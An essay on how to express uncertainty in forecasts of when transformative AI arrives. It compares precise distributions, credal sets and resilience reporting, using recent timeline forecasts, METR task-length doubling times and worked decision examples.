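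In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues against both short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that he thinks anyone with a narrow range of dates gives too little weight to the chance that their peers see things more clearly. He forecasts the arrival of AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

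Ord's forecast is wide, but it is a single probability distribution, so his credences are precise. He gives such AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2038 and about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. The ends of his interval are the points where the cumulative probability reaches 10% and 90%. A 90% interval would be wider but describe the same beliefs.

Someone with an imprecise timeline has a set of probability distributions over arrival dates rather than a single one. Suppose three experts put the probability that AI transforms the world by 2035 at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Ord suggests that mixing experts' distributions is a decent approach, and an equal mixture gives 0.5. Elkin and Wheeler would keep all three in a credal set, which gives a credence with edges at 0.2 and 0.8. A credence can be very imprecise even if every distribution in the set is narrow. For example, if one distribution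 is bunched around 2028 and another around 2040, they give very different probabilities to arrival by 2035.

The difference can affect people's plans. Ord considers writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that it comes too late, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a quicker project is worth 70% of that full value, Ord should write the book. But if his credence that the book comes too late ran from 0.1 to 0.4, the book would keep between 60% and 90% of its value, and maximality would permit either project. If the upper edge were 0.29 instead, the book would keep at least 71%, and maximality would forbid the quicker project. Ord's wide distribution avoids the question of where to put the edge only because he has settled on 1 in 5.

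### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has some of the shortest timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of reaching that point in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

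In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published much later dates. The July forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, fell in between.

| Forecast (2026) | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
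| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts) |

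These dates are answers to different questions and depend on different conditions, so the earliest and latest shouldn't be taken as the edges of a credence. The Institute's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which its median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the expert's probability of arrival by 2050 is closer to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Its range of 35% to 65% is apparently the spread of the authors' individual answers, not an imprecise credence.

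The Project's dates have moved quickly. Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030 until METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that it was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. They wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

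Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They use several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Keeping only the runs of their main model that match that 1.7 estimate gives a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. A person who couldn't choose between the methods could put one distribution from each into a credal set, but the edges would then depend on which methods the forecasters thought to try.

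### Why 2060 is out and 2040 may be in

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, with detailed forecasts. DiGiovanni objected in the comments that such forecasts are more precise than the evidence justifies. He imagines building a model and wondering whether the median for some quantity should be 40 or 50. If he can't find a reason to favour either number, or finds reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger, he will include 40, 50 and the numbers in between rather than pick one. But if he has to choose between 2030 and 2060 as his median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), he trusts his intuition that AI is progressing too fast for 2060.

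This suggests a rule for placing an edge, which is to exclude a median year only if he has reason to favour some other year over it. The rule excludes 2060 because 2030 is clearly better, even though he can't choose between 2060 and 2059. It wouldn't work to include every year that he can't choose between and a year already in the set. Nobody has a reason to favour 2030 over 2031, or 2031 over 2032, and thirty such steps would bring in 2060. Maximality works the same way as the first rule, since it forbids an option only if some single alternative beats it.

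On this rule, the upper edge of the range depends on how finely the forecaster can compare medians. Suppose the earliest median a forecaster would consider is 2030, and they can tell which of two medians is better only when the two are at least 15 years apart. Then the range includes 2044 but not 2045. If they could tell which was better at 10 years apart, the range would end at 2039.

DiGiovanni accepts something like this. He trusts his intuition about 2060 only as far as it sums up what he has learned from research on timelines and from cautious projections of AI progress. A newcomer who merely felt that 2060 was too far off couldn't exclude it. This partly explains the edge, because knowledge and evidence bear on what it is rational to believe. But it doesn't settle whether someone with DiGiovanni's knowledge should be able to distinguish medians 10 years apart or only medians 20 years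 apart. And the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still doesn't expect AGI until 2050.

Another commenter thought DiGiovanni was rejecting probabilities for unprecedented events altogether. DiGiovanni replied that beliefs about such events should be probabilistic but imprecise, and that their imprecision should increase gradually with factors such as lack of precedent. This again explains why one range should be wider than another, but not how wide either should be.

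### Choosing a doubling time

METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take. In January 2026, it published three estimates of how quickly this length doubles: 89 days based on models since 2024, 131 days based on models since 2023, and 196 days based on the full series since 2019.

Suppose the best model can now complete tasks that take people 16 hours, and we want to know when AI will complete tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. The length of tasks AI can complete would have to double log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 times.

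| Models used | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 440 days |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 665 days |

Someone who can't choose between these doubling times therefore has a range from about ten months to almost two years.

METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the example starts at that limit. If the best model could actually complete tasks of 24 hours, each wait would be shorter by about 0.6 doublings, which is 52 to 115 days. It would also be hard to tell when AI had reached 167 hours.

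There could be good reasons to leave out one of the doubling times. If new training methods changed the pace after 2023, older models are weak evidence about the current trend, and 196 days is too long. If the recent trend is based on only a few models, one or two unusually good ones could have distorted it, and 89 days may be too short. Either reason would bear on what it is rational to believe, but neither explains why the range should stop at exactly 89 or 196 days. Those figures depend on when the periods begin, and starting in the middle of 2024 would give a different number.

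In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, or about 122 and 137 days. Using only those two figures would give a much narrower range, about 410 to 465 days. Anyone who did so would need a reason to reject 89 days other than a preference for a figure in the middle.

The doubling time may also change. If it started at 89 days and each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 300 days to about 265. METR's November report suggests an even larger change. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which covers most of the period behind the 89 days. METR measured progress differently in that report, but if task lengths also started doubling twice as fast, the wait would be about 150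 days. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would put it between about 100 and 230 days. All of these waits are below the lower edge of 300 days, so a set based only on past trends could leave out the current one.

Individual experts' ranges can fail in the same way. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR is right, the lowest speedup we should now take seriously is about 1.3 times, the top of his range.

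### Why forecasters publish precise distributions

One of the AI 2027 forecasters agreed with DiGiovanni that nobody could determine the model's parameters precisely. He still thought the forecasts were valuable, because they introduce new ways of thinking about timelines and make the reasoning behind the forecasters' beliefs clearer than a discussion without numbers would. DiGiovanni replied that if the forecasters' beliefs should be imprecise, an imprecise forecast would be more transparent and could still be quantitative.

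AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes intuitive judgment as necessary because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses in detail is valuable even if each is unlikely. That is a good reason to write a detailed scenario, though it doesn't support having a precise credence in one.

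*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) combines judgment and measurement to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Let *u* be how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In the paper's simple model, *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder requires a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

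Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value of *u*. A METR study had found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, which is probably too high. If we keep Kokotajlo's other two estimates, the wait is about 44 months with a *u* of 1.04 and 13 months with a *u* of 4. These edges are better than most because each comes from a measurement that we have reason to think errs in a particular direction. But they are far apart, even before we allow for uncertainty about the other two estimates.

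Other numbers in the update have much less support. The model put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He lists reasons the model might be wrong, including factors that nobody has thought of, but these reasons don't favour 60% over 62%.

Precise distributions do have the advantage that new evidence can count clearly against them. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. When METR's figures implied a speedup that large, Lifland and colleagues accepted that the model had gone wrong and started looking for the reason. If they had published a credal set in which that probability ranged from 1% to 30%, the same news would have been surprising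 under some of its distributions but not under others.

This is a practical reason to publish at least one precise distribution, though it doesn't settle what anyone should believe. Forecasters could also publish several distributions and score each one. The AI Futures Project does something close to this by giving each author's forecast separately. Even so, all three authors could be wrong together. In August they were somewhat encouraged that three methods had given similar dates for the Automated Coder, but less than three months later they had to revise their forecasts sharply.

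### Acting on an imprecise timeline

DiGiovanni had another exchange under a later critique of AI 2027's timeline models, with a critic he calls Ryan, apparently Greenblatt. Ryan thinks an ideally rational person would have precise credences and maximize expected value, perhaps within some moral limits. In practice, he finds it useful to act on his best estimates, with extra caution about actions that could do great harm. He understood DiGiovanni to recommend taking an action only if it looks good across the whole interval of credences, and argued that this would lower expected value. He also thought an interval containing every plausible belief would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so people who followed the rule would do nothing.

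DiGiovanni replied that this isn't his rule. Under maximality, doing nothing has no special status. He also denied that the intervals have to be so wide, especially when people pursue local goals.

Suppose a student is choosing between a PhD in AI safety and a job. The PhD is worth 100 if transformative AI arrives after she finishes, and nothing otherwise. The job is worth 50 either way. If her credence that AI will arrive after she finishes ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected value of the PhD ranges from 30 to 80. The rule the critic attacked forbids the PhD if the job counts as the default, while maximality permits both options.

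A critic whose credence is 0.6 will say that taking the job lowers the student's expected value by 60 − 50 = 10. But on the function that gives 0.3, taking the job raises it by 20. So the complaint depends on having a precise credence, which DiGiovanni disputes. He doesn't claim imprecise credences lead to better results. He thinks principles for forming beliefs, including his own against arbitrary precision, should ultimately rest on something other than performance.

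The critic's argument is stronger for someone who makes many similar choices. If people face a hundred choices like the student's, and the late arrival they are betting on happens 60% of the time, always taking the job leaves them about 1,000 worse off in total. A record of good forecasts on such questions would give them a reason to trust 0.6. But nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, and the student can't make up for a bad guess by repeating the choice.

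### Reporting how far a forecast might move

Forecasters may be able to express their doubts without giving up precise numbers. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving an exact estimate together with its resilience, which is how far the person expects the estimate to move if they learn or think more. For example, someone might say that the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year is 12%, and that they expect this estimate to move by 6 percentage points after another five hours of work. Or they might say they are 95% confident that the median superforecaster's answer would be between 0% and 45%.

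Lewis mainly argues against rounding and vague words. Replacing 12% with 10% loses information, and the error carries into any longer calculation that uses the estimate. Studies of forecasting found that sorting probabilities into seven bins made all forecasters significantly less accurate, including mediocre ones. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only the superforecasters, and rounding to the nearest 5% had no significant effect even on them. Lewis thinks these finer distinctions probably still carry some information, and that the studies were too small to detect it.

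This is a good argument against rounding a number that carries information, but less clearly one against using a credal set. Someone who says "10 to 15%" because they can't choose between those values hasn't rounded a best guess of 12% to 10%, and may not have a best guess at all. Some people who give such a range, though, mean only that they expect their credence to end up there after more thought, and Lewis's method lets them say so clearly.

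Forecasters can also judge resilience by checking how far their earlier estimates moved, a kind of evidence that is usually unavailable for the edges of a credal set. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months early in 2026. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years between August and November. Improvements to the forecasting model can also move a median without any new events. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes a shift of roughly three to five years in the median for full coding automation to such improvements. A forecaster who expected their median to move by no more than a few months before spring would have to explain why it would be so much more stable than in the past.

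Lewis avoids the question of where a credal set should stop, because his forecaster has a precise credence. The edges of the range from 0% to 45% follow from the choice of 95% and a prediction about other people's answers, which someone could check by asking them. However, the forecaster still has to pick 12% over 13%, and an expected change of 6 points over 7. Adding the expected change doesn't remove any of the comparisons Joyce would object to. If the forecaster thinks their credence is equally likely to rise to 18% or fall to 6%, the average is still 12%, so they still think a famine is less likely than an event with a 12.5% chance.

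A comment under the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shows what the two sides disagree about. The commenter first placed his timelines between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones he was considering, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Lewis would have him report his current medians and how far he expects them to move. DiGiovanni would ask whether he had any reason to prefer those medians to his original ones, and would include both if he didn't.

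The choice between the two methods affects what someone in Ord's position should do next. When a decision depends heavily on a shaky estimate, Lewis recommends trying to improve the estimate, and acting on the current number if there is no time or more work doesn't help. Someone who puts the chance that a book comes too late at 1 in 5 should then write it, even if they expect that figure to change a lot. If their credence instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, they may either write the book or take the quicker project, and further study will settle the choice only if it moves the whole range below or above 0.3.
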